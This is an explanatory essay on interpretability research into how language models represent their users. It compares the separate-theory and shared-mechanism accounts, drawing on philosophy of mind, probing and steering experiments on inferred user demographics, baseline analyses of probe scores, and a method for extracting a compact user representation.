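# How language models represent their users and operators: a separate theory of people or shared machinery

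## The two accounts and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Suppose a user tells the model that a team meeting is on Tuesday and asks for help preparing, but a calendar entry earlier in the conversation shows the meeting on Wednesday. A useful reply should plan for Wednesday and point out the mix-up. The model can point it out only if something in the network registers that the user thinks the meeting is on Tuesday.

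The user is the person who writes to the model, and the user model is whatever inside the network carries information about the user and affects the output. Networks carry a good deal of this information, including a person's likely age, mood, wants and beliefs. The definition is compatible with two broad accounts of how the network is organised. On the separate-theory account, the user model is a distinct body of knowledge about people, with its own representations and processing. On the shared-mechanism account, the network models users with machinery that also does other work, such as following the characters in a story or tracking which object is in which box.

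If the user model is separate, engineers could inspect or correct it without changing the rest of the network. If it runs on shared machinery, they should expect corrections to have side effects, which could include changes in the model's own behavior.

### How a chat model processes a conversation

A conversation usually opens with a system prompt, which holds instructions from the operator, the business or developer that deploys the model. Turns by the user and the assistant follow. The assistant is the character that developers train the model to speak as. The network receives all of this as one text, with special markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The network therefore receives the user as labeled text, much like a character in a play script.

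*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes what happens to the text next. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Much of this revision happens in a step called attention, where the list at one position takes in information from earlier positions. The list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

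An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and word position. In the meeting example, the activation at the end of the user's message could hold the calendar's Wednesday, the user's Tuesday and the clash between them, but it has no labelled slot for each. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, many artificial neurons each respond to several concepts, so a researcher can rarely find a fact about the user by looking at a single number.

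Language models learn to represent their users through training rather than explicit programming. A model first learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, and developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Before it is fine-tuned as an assistant, it has already learned to continue novels, interviews and forum arguments, which are full of people who know different things. This gives the shared-mechanism account some initial plausibility, though fine-tuning could still add new machinery for representing users.

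### Probes, steering and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. To build one for the day a user expects a meeting, a researcher would write several hundred conversations in which some users expect it on Tuesday and others on Wednesday, record an activation *x* from each, and fit a list of weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w·x* is positive for one group and negative for the other. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe that Bürger and colleagues built to separate true statements from false ones. It classified a test set of unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B, and some preprocessing. This shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not whether the network ever uses it.

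Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is running and watches how the output changes. If adding the direction for "the user expects Wednesday" makes the assistant stop correcting the user, then something later in the network depends on that direction. In all such experiments, adding too large a multiple produces activations that never occur naturally, and any odd behaviour may then only mean that the model has stopped working properly.

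Ablation disables part of a network, for instance by setting a component's output to zero or to its average value, or by deleting one direction from the activations. The researcher then tests which abilities got worse. If one ability is lost and related ones remain, that is good evidence that the disabled part mattered specifically to the lost ability. Finding no loss is weaker evidence that the part didn't matter, because other components can sometimes do the same job.

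More ambitious methods try to follow a computation step by step. Circuit tracing describes the network's activity as features and maps how they feed into one another. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to one recognisable concept. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the trace runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The method takes a lot of manual labour and works only for some prompts.

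### The same argument about human minds

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over how people work out what others think, an ability called mindreading or theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) lays out the two main positions.

Theory-theory holds that people tacitly know a set of principles that connect mental states with perception, behaviour and one another. One such principle is roughly that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. If you know that a colleague wants to attend a meeting and believes it is on Tuesday, you can use this principle to predict that the colleague will turn up on Tuesday. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build this theory the way scientists build theirs,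 by forming hypotheses and revising them against evidence, and that the learning mechanism they use also serves other purposes. Nativists such as Alan Leslie think much of the theory is innate and place it in a module dedicated to mental states. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols describe what these views share more loosely, as the claim that people predict behaviour using an internally represented body of information about psychology, some of which may be wrong.

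Robert Gordon and Jane Heal challenged this picture in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an early ally. According to their simulation theory, people have little need for stored principles about minds because they can experiment on their own minds. The clearest description of how that would work comes from two critics, Stich and Nichols (1992). *Folk Psychology* compares two engineers who want to know how a new plane will behave. One calculates the answer from aerodynamic theory, and the other tests a model in a wind tunnel. Just imagining the test would not help the second engineer, who would then have to rely on stored knowledge about planes. But someone predicting another person has a working human mind to experiment with. Normally that mind uses its beliefs and desires to reach a decision, then passes the decision to whatever controls action. In a simulation, the person disconnects the last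 step and feeds in pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's. The resulting decision serves as the prediction.

Daniel Dennett suspected that simulation was really a form of theory-theory. Someone pretending to be a suspension bridge in a high wind relies on what they know about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other and don't resemble bridges. If two systems are alike in the relevant way, an observer can learn about one by running the process in the other, even without knowing how the process works. This answer seems right for humans, but it assumes a similarity that is much less secure when one of the two systems is a language model.

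Few people now defend either position in pure form. Heal herself restricts simulation to rational transitions between thoughts. If someone wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it, we can predict that they will phone the restaurant just by imagining the same desire and belief and seeing what follows. But predicting how a drug will affect someone's state of mind requires information about the drug. Nichols and Stich have defended a hybrid with theory at the centre and simulation as a supplement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that both processes play important roles, but no settled view of which does what. Stich and Nichols (1997) argue in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* that "simulation" covers so many different processes that asking which theory wins is not useful. Anyone who asks this question about a neural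 network should therefore say exactly which process is in dispute.

### Evidence that separated the two in people

Simulation theory predicts a distinctive kind of mistake. To simulate someone else, people have to set aside their own beliefs and preferences, which takes effort. When they don't fully succeed, they attribute their own outlook or knowledge to someone who lacks it. People often make these egocentric errors. The best-known form is the curse of knowledge, in which people assume others know what they know. For example, someone who has seen a calendar entry for Wednesday may expect a colleague to come that day even after hearing the colleague say Tuesday.

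Simulation theorists count such errors as support for their account, but they are only limited support, because someone relying on a theory of people can make the same mistake. If that theory includes the tacit rule "people generally know the facts that concern them", they will also expect the colleague on Wednesday. Errors that grow with the strength of the predictor's own conviction, or that no sensible rule would generate, would help distinguish the two accounts.

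People also make errors in the opposite direction, which Stich and Nichols use as evidence against simulation theory. In experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, a child and another person both saw that a container held only one kind of sweet. The experimenter then moved a sweet into an opaque bag, out of the other person's sight, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds can easily infer for themselves what kind of sweet is in the bag, but a substantial majority denied that the other person knew. If they had run the other person's information through their own reasoning, they would have answered correctly. Stich and Nichols conclude that the children were applying an incomplete theory, which included knowledge through seeing but not yet knowledge through inference.

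Their other argument concerns how people's beliefs about minds affect their predictions. A wind tunnel gives the right result whether or not the engineer understands turbulence. Similarly, a simulated prediction should be right even if the predictor has false beliefs about psychology, provided the predictor's mind works like the target's and receives the right pretend inputs. A prediction from a theory can be wrong wherever the theory is false or incomplete. Stich and Nichols call predictions that depend in this way on what the predictor knows "cognitively penetrable". In their first example, researchers in a shopping mall asked passers-by to judge the quality of several identical garments laid out in a row. People strongly preferred the ones on the right, but when asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them said no. Few people who imagine the scene predict that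 they would choose that way, though according to simulation theory their own decision-making should have produced the same preference.

Heal replied that evidence of this kind does not decide the matter. She restricts simulation to rational processes, and a preference for whatever lies on the right is not based on a reason, so her account never claimed that simulation would capture it. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* rejects the restriction as unprincipled. The objection is fair, since a theory is hard to test if its defenders can dismiss failed predictions as cases of irrationality.

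Further evidence comes from paired deficits, in which people lose an ability and also lose the ability to recognise it in others. Huntington's disease impairs the experience of disgust, and patients also have trouble recognising disgust in other people's faces, even though their perception and knowledge about disgust are intact. That fits simulation theory well, but the same patients can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces, which led Luca Barlassina to propose a hybrid account. Two abilities that fail together probably depend on a common part, but the failure alone doesn't show what that part does. In a 1985 study, for example, 16 of 20 autistic children failed a test of attributing a false belief. Gordon connected this with the finding that many autistic children do little pretend play, arguing that both abilities need a mind that can run on pretend inputs. Leslie explained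 the same pairing within theory-theory, as a difficulty in forming representations of other representations.

### Three kinds of sharing

The human debate compares one's own mind with everyone else's. Language models need finer distinctions, because "shared machinery" can mean at least three things:

- Sharing across people: the same machinery serves the user, characters in stories and third parties who come up in conversation.
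- Sharing between self and other: the same machinery serves the assistant's own states and the user's.
- Sharing with general computation: the same machinery also serves tasks that involve no minds at all, such as tracking which object is where.

A model can share machinery in one of these ways and not in another. It might use a single system for everyone in the text except the assistant. It might represent the assistant and the user with the same machinery but track objects separately. In the meeting example, it could also record "user: Tuesday" and "calendar: Wednesday" by the same procedure that records "red box: key" and "blue box: coin", with nothing in that procedure specific to minds.

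The kinds of sharing also have different implications for the two accounts. Theory-theory was always about people in general, so sharing across people counts only against an extreme version of the separate-theory account, in which the network has knowledge reserved for users. Simulation theory claims that machinery is shared between self and other. Sharing with general computation fits neither classic position well, because it would mean that the relevant part of the processing has no distinct knowledge of people and doesn't use a self as a stand-in for others. Some published failures of language models point to general computation. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which a character finds a bag that holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the older model GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the character believed the label. Pi and colleagues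 found that many errors of this type disappeared once the text said that a transparent bag lets people see what is inside. In those cases, a gap in the model's knowledge of bags had looked like a failure to understand minds. Results from prompts that ask a model to take a character's perspective before answering are similarly hard to interpret.

Part of the human debate doesn't apply to language models. A person who simulates someone else uses a system that mainly runs their own life, but a language model learns to predict other people's words before it learns to be the assistant. If the assistant and the user turn out to share machinery, the network may be applying to the assistant what it learned about people from text. Peter Carruthers makes a related argument about humans, against Goldman. If knowledge of other minds were built on self-knowledge, he argues, we would expect to find people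 who introspect normally but have lost the ability to represent other minds, and no such cases are known. Evidence of sharing between self and other would therefore show that both use the same machinery, but it would take additional evidence, perhaps from different stages of training, to show what that machinery was originally for.

The argument from cognitive penetrability also needs changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* distinguishes two senses of "folk psychology". In the externalist sense it is, roughly, the theory implicit in how people talk about minds, and in the internalist sense it is a body of information inside the head. A language model is trained on talk about minds, so its output will reflect the theory in the externalist sense whatever its internal organisation. Its training text may well also include write-ups of the shopping-mall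 experiment. A better test would start from a quirk in the model's own choices, such as a preference for the last option in a list, and have the model predict a user's choice from the same list. If the prediction showed the same quirk, and still showed it after the prompt included a statement that position doesn't affect people, that would be evidence for simulation. A prediction that followed the prompt would suggest that the model was using a theory.

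### Representation and mechanism

The experiments are easy to misread unless we also distinguish representation from mechanism. A representation is the direction in the activations that carries a piece of information. The mechanism consists of the components that compute that information and those that read it. Two pieces of information can have separate representations and a common mechanism, or the reverse.

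A toy network makes the point. Let its activations consist of two numbers. The first carries the day the model has read in the calendar and the second carries the day the user named, with +1 for Wednesday and −1 for Tuesday. In the meeting example the activation is then

*x* = (1, −1).

The direction for the calendar's day is *a* = (1, 0) and the direction for the user's day is *u* = (0, 1). They are perpendicular, since *a·u* = 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the calendar's day perfectly and picks up nothing about the user's day. From the directions alone, these appear to be separate systems.

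We can now add a component that answers questions about days. It computes *y* = *q·x*, where *q* depends on the question, and outputs "Wednesday" if *y* is positive and "Tuesday" if *y* is negative. When the question is "When is the meeting?", the rest of the network supplies *q* = (1, 0), which gives *y* = 1 and the answer "Wednesday". When the question is "When does the user think the meeting is?", it supplies *q* = (0, 1), which gives *y* = −1 and the answer "Tuesday". The same component produces both answers, so disabling it would destroy both abilities, even though the meeting's day and the user's belief about it are represented in separate coordinates of *x*.

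The same toy can produce an egocentric error. Suppose the selection is imprecise and the question about the user yields *q* = (0.6, 0.4). Then *y* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the component answers "Wednesday", attributing the calendar's day to the user. With *q* = (0.4, 0.6), *y* = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the answer is correct, but by a small margin. Steering by one unit along the calendar's direction then changes the activation to (2, −1), which leaves the user's coordinate unchanged but gives *y* = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and flips the answer about the user.

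Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes perpendicular directions even less informative. Similarity between two directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, the cosine typically has a size of about 1/√*d*, which for *d* = 4,096 is 1/64, or roughly 0.016. The directions for almost any two unrelated properties will therefore be nearly perpendicular. We should expect a small cosine by default between a direction for the assistant's emotions and one for the user's, a case that comes up with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A large cosine is more surprising and deserves more weight.

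The reverse arrangement is just as possible. A network could represent both days along the same direction but at different positions, with "Wednesday" in the activations over the calendar entry and "Tuesday" in those over the user's message. A probe trained on one would then work equally well on the other, even though different components might read the two.

Philosophers encountered a similar distinction when they tried to define simulation. Goldman required that the simulating state resemble the state it simulates. Susan Hurley objected that a sufficiently clever reasoner could use detailed knowledge of how vision works to construct an accurate mental image of a banana. The image would resemble what another person sees, but the reasoner would have produced it entirely from theory. She concluded that simulation means reusing the same mechanism. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either,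 because someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses their visual system but isn't simulating a person looking at a banana. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires both resemblance and reuse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simulation theory* (2000) emphasizes mechanism, specifically the reuse of the mental resources that serve one's own thinking.

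Heal added a complication by imagining a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones, and asking whether the second simulates the first. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft thought a single mechanism more likely, partly because it is more economical. But training doesn't guarantee an economical neural network, and it could produce two near-copies of one circuit. The copies would behave alike, so only intervening on one at a time would reveal that there are two.

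### What each test can decide

Decoding, which uses a probe to find information about the user, is the easiest test to run but does the least to distinguish the two accounts, because both require the information to be present in the model. Research on mirror neurons shows the risk of relying on this kind of evidence. These cells fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another do so, and simulation theorists took them to be the mechanism for understanding others. Critics replied that the recordings show a correlation with understanding, but not whether the cells contribute to it.

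Transfer is a stricter test of a probe. A researcher trains the probe on one kind of subject, such as story characters, and applies it to another, such as users. Success is evidence of a common representation, provided that the probe isn't just detecting vocabulary. A probe for sadness may respond to sad words regardless of whose sadness they describe, so the obvious control is to use texts in which one party is sad and the other cheerful. Failure means that the model represents the two kinds of subject along different directions, but the toy network shows that this is little evidence about the mechanism.

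Steering spillover tests whether steering the user model changes anything else. The main difficulty in interpreting the result is that the assistant responds to the user. If steering makes the user look angry, a well-functioning assistant will become more careful, even if the user model is entirely separate. A change is informative when it makes no sense as a response, for instance if steering the user's represented belief about the meeting alters the assistant's own answer about the calendar.

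Selective ablation comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it shows what a component is needed for. If disabling certain components ruined the model's grasp of what users believe, but not its grasp of story characters or of its own answers, or its ability to track objects, the result would strongly support the extreme form of the separate-theory account. If only its grasp of users and characters suffered, that would indicate a theory of people in general. Losses that extended to the assistant's own states or to object tracking would favour the shared-mechanism account, as long as the model could still read and write normally. If every ability suffered, the researcher would learn only that the disabled components were basic.

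Error patterns can be tested without access to the inside of the network, so these tests are the easiest to run, but they are also the most open to rival explanations. Correct answers fit every account. Egocentric errors suggest shared machinery for self and other, for the same reason as in people. This evidence also has the same weakness as in people, since a learned rule that users usually know the facts would produce the same errors. Errors like those of four-year-olds, in which the model draws an inference itself but doesn't attribute it to a user with the same information, would suggest a separate theory.

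| Test | Separate-theory account predicts | Shared-mechanism account predicts | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding: can a probe read the user's state? | Yes | Yes | Any success |
| Transfer: does a probe trained on characters or on the assistant work on users? | Fails from assistant to user; may succeed from characters to user if the theory covers people in general | Succeeds wherever the representation is common | Success that rests on vocabulary; failure, because one circuit can read different directions |
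| Steering spillover: does a push on the user model change anything else? | Changes only how the assistant treats the user | Also changes the assistant's own states, other people's states or unrelated tasks | A change in the assistant that makes sense as a response to the altered user |
| Selective ablation: which abilities fail together? | Knowledge of users fails alone, or together with knowledge of other people | The assistant's own states or object tracking fail too, while general language ability survives | Loss of everything; no loss, because other components do the same job |
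| Error patterns: what kinds of mistakes occur? | Gaps that match a missing or false principle; predictions shift with what the prompt claims about psychology | Egocentric errors that grow with the strength of the model's own information; the model's own quirks reappear in its predictions | Correct answers; egocentric errors that a rule such as "people know the facts" would also produce |

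## Reading a user's age, gender and education from activations

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, which the group took as evidence that the chat model builds an internal model of its user. Garg (2026) later showed in *How High Is 0.6?* that a simple classifier using words and word fragments predicts the same traits about as well as the probes.

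### What writing gives away

Behavioural tests had already shown that language models can guess such traits from ordinary prose. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter 2023–24 round of the MATS research programme, tested GPT-3.5 on essays that people had written for their dating profiles in 2012, about 300 words per person, asking one question at a time about the author. GPT-3.5 identified gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing from the make-up of the population. It also beat that baseline on education (79% against 56%) and ethnicity (82% against 60%). It did much worse than the baseline on sexuality. On age, it was right somewhat more often than the baseline but gave slightly worse probabilities.

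Explicit clues explain little of the result on gender, since removing every profile with words that indicate the writer's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Memorised profiles don't seem to explain it either, because GPT-3.5 still reached 80% on student essays too recent for its training data. Staab and colleagues had found in 2023 that larger models infer such traits from Reddit posts better than smaller ones do.

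A model can infer these traits without having a model of its *user*. The people on the dating site were not talking to GPT-3.5, and inferring who is likely to have written a text helps a model predict it. *Language Models Model Us* treated users as one more kind of author. It also predicted that fine-tuning for chat would create a special role for the current user, and that the model would hold beliefs about this user that it doesn't hold about people in general. That prediction is close to the separate-theory account, but guesses about dating profiles can't test it.

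### Reading probes and control probes

Chen and colleagues examined the model's internal activations instead. Because they had few real conversations with users of known age or income, they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to play the users. Each conversation had an intended label: child, adolescent, adult or older adult for age; female or male for gender; and one of three levels for education or socioeconomic status. They initially included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 identify the intended trait from each conversation. Its answers matched the labels for 88% of the conversations on age, 93% on gender and 95% on socioeconomic status.

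The researchers trained two kinds of probe on activations from different positions. For a *reading probe*, they add a prompt about the user after the conversation and take the activation there. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which trains probes in the same way, uses an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" as the prompt. A *control probe* uses the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. The reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96.

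The difference matters more than the small gap in accuracy suggests. A prompt about the user's age can cause the network to compute an age that it might otherwise never have computed. When a control probe succeeds, the information is present without such a prompt, which is closer to what we would want from a user model.

The group then built the probes into a dashboard that showed people, as they chatted, what the model had apparently inferred about them. Users could correct an inference, and the correction changed the model's activations. *Language Models Model Us* reports that 19 people tried it and that the probes' average accuracy across traits rose from about 55% early in a conversation to about 80% later. The study did test the probes on real people, but the sample was small. If the participants were similar to one another, a probe that gave the same answer for everyone could also score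 well. Users who can see the display may also change how they write.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reported similar directions in several open-weight chatbots and tested the gender probe outside the synthetic data. Without further training, the probe identified people's self-reported gender from their Reddit comments with 89.5% accuracy. It can't have done this by recognising how GPT-3.5 writes a female character, so the result is better evidence than any score on the role-played conversations.

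It is still hard to say what the probe picked up, because real people mention husbands, beards and pregnancies too, and a word-based classifier trained on the same synthetic data might also do well on Reddit. But Reddit commenters are writing to each other rather than to a chatbot, so the transfer suggests that the same direction encodes gender for chatbot users and for writers generally. The network would then be using a shared representation for different people, although if a comment is formatted as a user's message, the network treats its writer as a user.

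### Floor, ceiling and headroom

How impressive a probe's score is depends on how well simpler methods do. A score of 0.94 is impressive if nothing simpler gets above 0.50, but not if counting words gets 0.93. Garg therefore compares each score with two reference points to put the scores on a common scale.

Let *T* be the property the probe predicts, *I* everything the network received as input, and *O* a restricted description of that input, which the researcher chooses to fit the question. The *floor* is the best score anyone could get from *O*, and the *ceiling* is the best score anyone could get from *I*. For a property measured on a continuous scale, the score is the share of its variance that a prediction accounts for, which gives

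floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*).

Var(*T* | *O*) is the uncertainty about *T* that remains once *O* is known, and E averages it over all inputs. The floor is therefore 0 if *O* says nothing about *T*, and 1 if *O* settles it completely. The difference between ceiling and floor is the *headroom*. A probe can show that the network has extracted something beyond *O* only if its score lies in that range, and the share of the range that it covers is

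*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance for categories such as gender. The baseline for user traits comes from classifiers that receive only weighted counts of single words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters in each conversation. These classifiers use no pretrained model, so they learn how words such as "pension" or "university" relate to a user's traits only from the labeled training conversations.

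The ceiling is a weaker part of the method here. Finding it would require the best possible reader of these conversations, and no one has one, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the reading probe scores 0.94 and the floor is 0.92:

*U* = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg calculates *U* as 0.27 from unrounded figures. Taken literally, this means the probe recovers about a quarter of what the word counts miss. But the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94. At the lower end, *U* would be 0.05 / 0.11, or about 0.45, and at the upper end it would be 0. A ceiling below 1 would also raise *U*. If some conversations don't reveal the user's gender and the best possible reader scores 0.96, *U* would be 0.02 / 0.04, or 0.5. Because the gap between the floor and the ceiling is so small, *U* is almost uninformative, and Garg relies on comparing the scores directly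 instead.

| Trait | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone (95% interval) | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no LLaMa2Chat conversations released |
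| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

The accuracy of every reading probe falls within the interval for the classifier that uses wording alone, and that of every control probe falls below the classifier's point estimate. Garg also ran this classifier on the user's turns without the assistant's replies and got almost the same accuracy, 0.91 to 0.98. The cues are therefore in what the role-played user writes, and the scores can be explained without the assistant's habits, such as talking down to children.

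Some of those cues have little to do with the traits. Accuracy drops by 6 to 16 percentage points in the last column, where the training and test conversations come from different generators, so part of what the classifier learned was evidently how GPT-3.5 portrays teenagers. This also helps explain why the word-based classifier beats GPT-4 at identifying the intended age, 98% to 88%. The classifier has trained on thousands of labelled conversations from the same sources and has learned how they mark each age group, but it surely doesn't understand age better than GPT-4 does.

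### Why a tie is not a refutation

The published accuracies can't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model, because the scripts were written to display each trait, so the label is already in the text. Garg explicitly rejects reading the table as showing that it has none.

A more general argument supports the same conclusion. A network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does, even if the network has a model of the user. A probe could score 0.94 by reading the network's representation of the user as a woman, or by adding up traces of words that the female characters in these scripts tend to use, which the network could carry forward without representing the user's gender. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and only a very poor user model would give a lower score than the traces.

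Other well-known probing results hold up under the same test, so the method doesn't undermine every claim. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that models represent whether a statement is true. Garg trained a word-based classifier on their statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation. It scored 0.49, about chance, because what it had learned about number words didn't help with vocabulary. Probes with the same training and test data scored 0.97, so they were reading something other than the surface of the sentences. This gives *U* = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

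The existing user-trait data allow a weaker version of this test. One could train the gender probe only on GPT-3.5's conversations and test it on LLaMa2Chat's, where a classifier based on word counts alone scores 0.76. If the probe still scored 0.94 there, it would close three quarters of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. If it fell to 0.76, as the word-count classifier does, that would be evidence that it had been relying on style. Without that comparison, the Reddit result is the closest substitute, but it needs its own wording-only baseline.

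### What steering adds

The 2024 result has a good defense against these objections. Floors and ceilings concern correlation, and Garg says the method doesn't test whether a network uses the information. Chen and colleagues tested this by steering the model along the directions their probes had found, and its answers changed.

In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues first measured how cues in the user's messages affect the internal representation, for example by deleting a single word and recording how much the probe's prediction changed. They then used 120 user requests to measure how changing the representation affects the answer. According to the poster, steering had the same effects on the output as stating the user's traits in the prompt. When they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested rose in steps.

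Steering shows that later parts of the network respond to the direction, which no probe score could show. The graded effect on prices also makes it unlikely that steering simply broke the model, since a broken model would hardly produce such orderly prices.

It is less clear what the direction represents. A direction that meant "this user is wealthy" would raise the prices, but so would one that meant "expensive things are the topic" or "this text has an upmarket tone", neither of which refers to the user, because language models continue a text in the manner it began. The match with prompting doesn't rule out these readings, because a sentence about a rich user also makes wealth a topic of the conversation.

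A large study of real conversations suggests that topic is a serious rival to demographics as an explanation for differences in a model's advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took existing conversations whose users had reported their demographics and added questions on which a model's advice could matter, such as what salary to ask for. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job hunting or travel, predicted the advice better than any other feature they examined, including the user's age and gender.

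Even if the direction represents the user's wealth, the steering result fits both accounts, because a good assistant would suggest different things to a wealthier user however the network is organised. The follow-up calls the user model "a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition", which goes well beyond this evidence. Testing whether the mechanism is social would have required looking for effects where the user's wealth is irrelevant, such as in how the model continues a story about someone else.

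### Traits that the wording doesn't give away

Real conversations avoid this problem because nobody in them is writing to display a trait. Neplenbroek and colleagues used two collections of them. PRISM holds 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other holds 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States. Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly beat guessing, but not by much. With two equally common groups, their best F1 scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for random guessing. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. The researchers also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to name the traits of the PRISM users. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

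On the scripted data in *Reading Between the Prompts*, by contrast, probes reach 100% accuracy. Users in that data introduce themselves in set sentences that either state the trait or give no information about it. Probes trained on explicit cues can fail on natural conversations, which *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) uses to learn its representation of the user.

However, low scores on real conversations don't show that a user model is missing. Garg points out that headroom, the gap between the baseline score and the best possible score, can disappear in two ways. In the role-played conversations, simple word counts already give the answer, so the baseline is almost as high as the best possible score. In real ones, the best possible score may itself be close to the baseline, because the text may reveal too little about the user. For example, even an excellent reader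 may be unable to infer someone's education from a request for a pasta recipe.

Garg demonstrates the second possibility with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the data became noisier, the ceiling on the probe's score for one internal quantity, which can be calculated exactly for this task, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the headroom it recovered hardly changed (0.78 before, 0.82 after), so the lower score is not evidence of a worse representation. A score of 70 on real conversations could likewise be close to the best possible. Having careful human readers guess the same traits from the same conversations would give at least a rough idea of the ceiling.

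Better data would let a reader infer the trait from the text, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the probe's training examples. Age would be a good candidate. One user might mention starting school in the year the Berlin Wall came down, and another in the year the first iPhone went on sale. Anyone who knows the dates can work out that the first user is in their early forties and the second in their mid-twenties. Researchers would train the probe on one set of events and test it on another. A word-based classifier that had learned to associate "Berlin" with older users should do poorly on test messages that mention Chernobyl instead, and the researchers could measure its score to check. If it did poorly and the probe did well, the probe would be reading an age that the network had worked out.

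That would show that the network represents an age, but the age might be associated with the text in general rather than with the user. To test whether it is the user's age, each message should mention two people, such as the user and a colleague, with their events swapped in half of the messages. Events that suggest an older or younger person would then appear equally often whatever the user's age, so the probe could succeed only if the network represented who started school when.

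The same messages could help to separate the two accounts. If a probe trained on users' ages also predicted the colleague's age correctly, the network would be representing both people in the same way. Researchers could also steer the model's representation of the user's age upwards and then ask what year the colleague was born. The user's age should not affect that answer, so a change would suggest that the model uses a shared representation for both people. They should also ask about the age of a building. If that answer changed too, the steering direction would probably represent age in general.

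## A compact user representation that can be read and rewritten

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on traits they had assigned to role-played users. These labels describe the user, but the model may have inferred something different. If it mistakes a retired engineer for a student, its explanations will suit a student, and a probe that correctly outputs "retired" won't explain why. To study how the model represents the user, researchers therefore need labels that record what the model inferred, including its mistakes.

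In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Ali Holmov and colleagues ask the model about the user and use its answers as labels. They then train a list of 128 numbers to encode those answers, and show that changing the list changes the answers. The list looks more like a separate user model than anything a probe can find, though the training may explain much of the resemblance.

### Using the model's answers as labels

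Belief Self-Distillation (BSD) starts by giving a language model a conversation and asking it multiple-choice questions about the user. One question asks what is most likely true about the user's underlying intent, with "good-faith" and "abusive" as answers. Holmov and colleagues record the probability the model gives to each answer letter. They ask about every attribute at least four times, varying the wording and the order of the options so that a preference for the letter A isn't mistaken for a belief about the user. They use the average over these versions as the training target and call it the model's belief about the user, which here means only a probability distribution over answers.

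The questionnaire covers 13 attributes with 44 possible values in total. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight mostly concern how the user deals with the assistant, such as whether they trust AI, tolerate its errors, or want the truth rather than confirmation. One is the user's emotional state.

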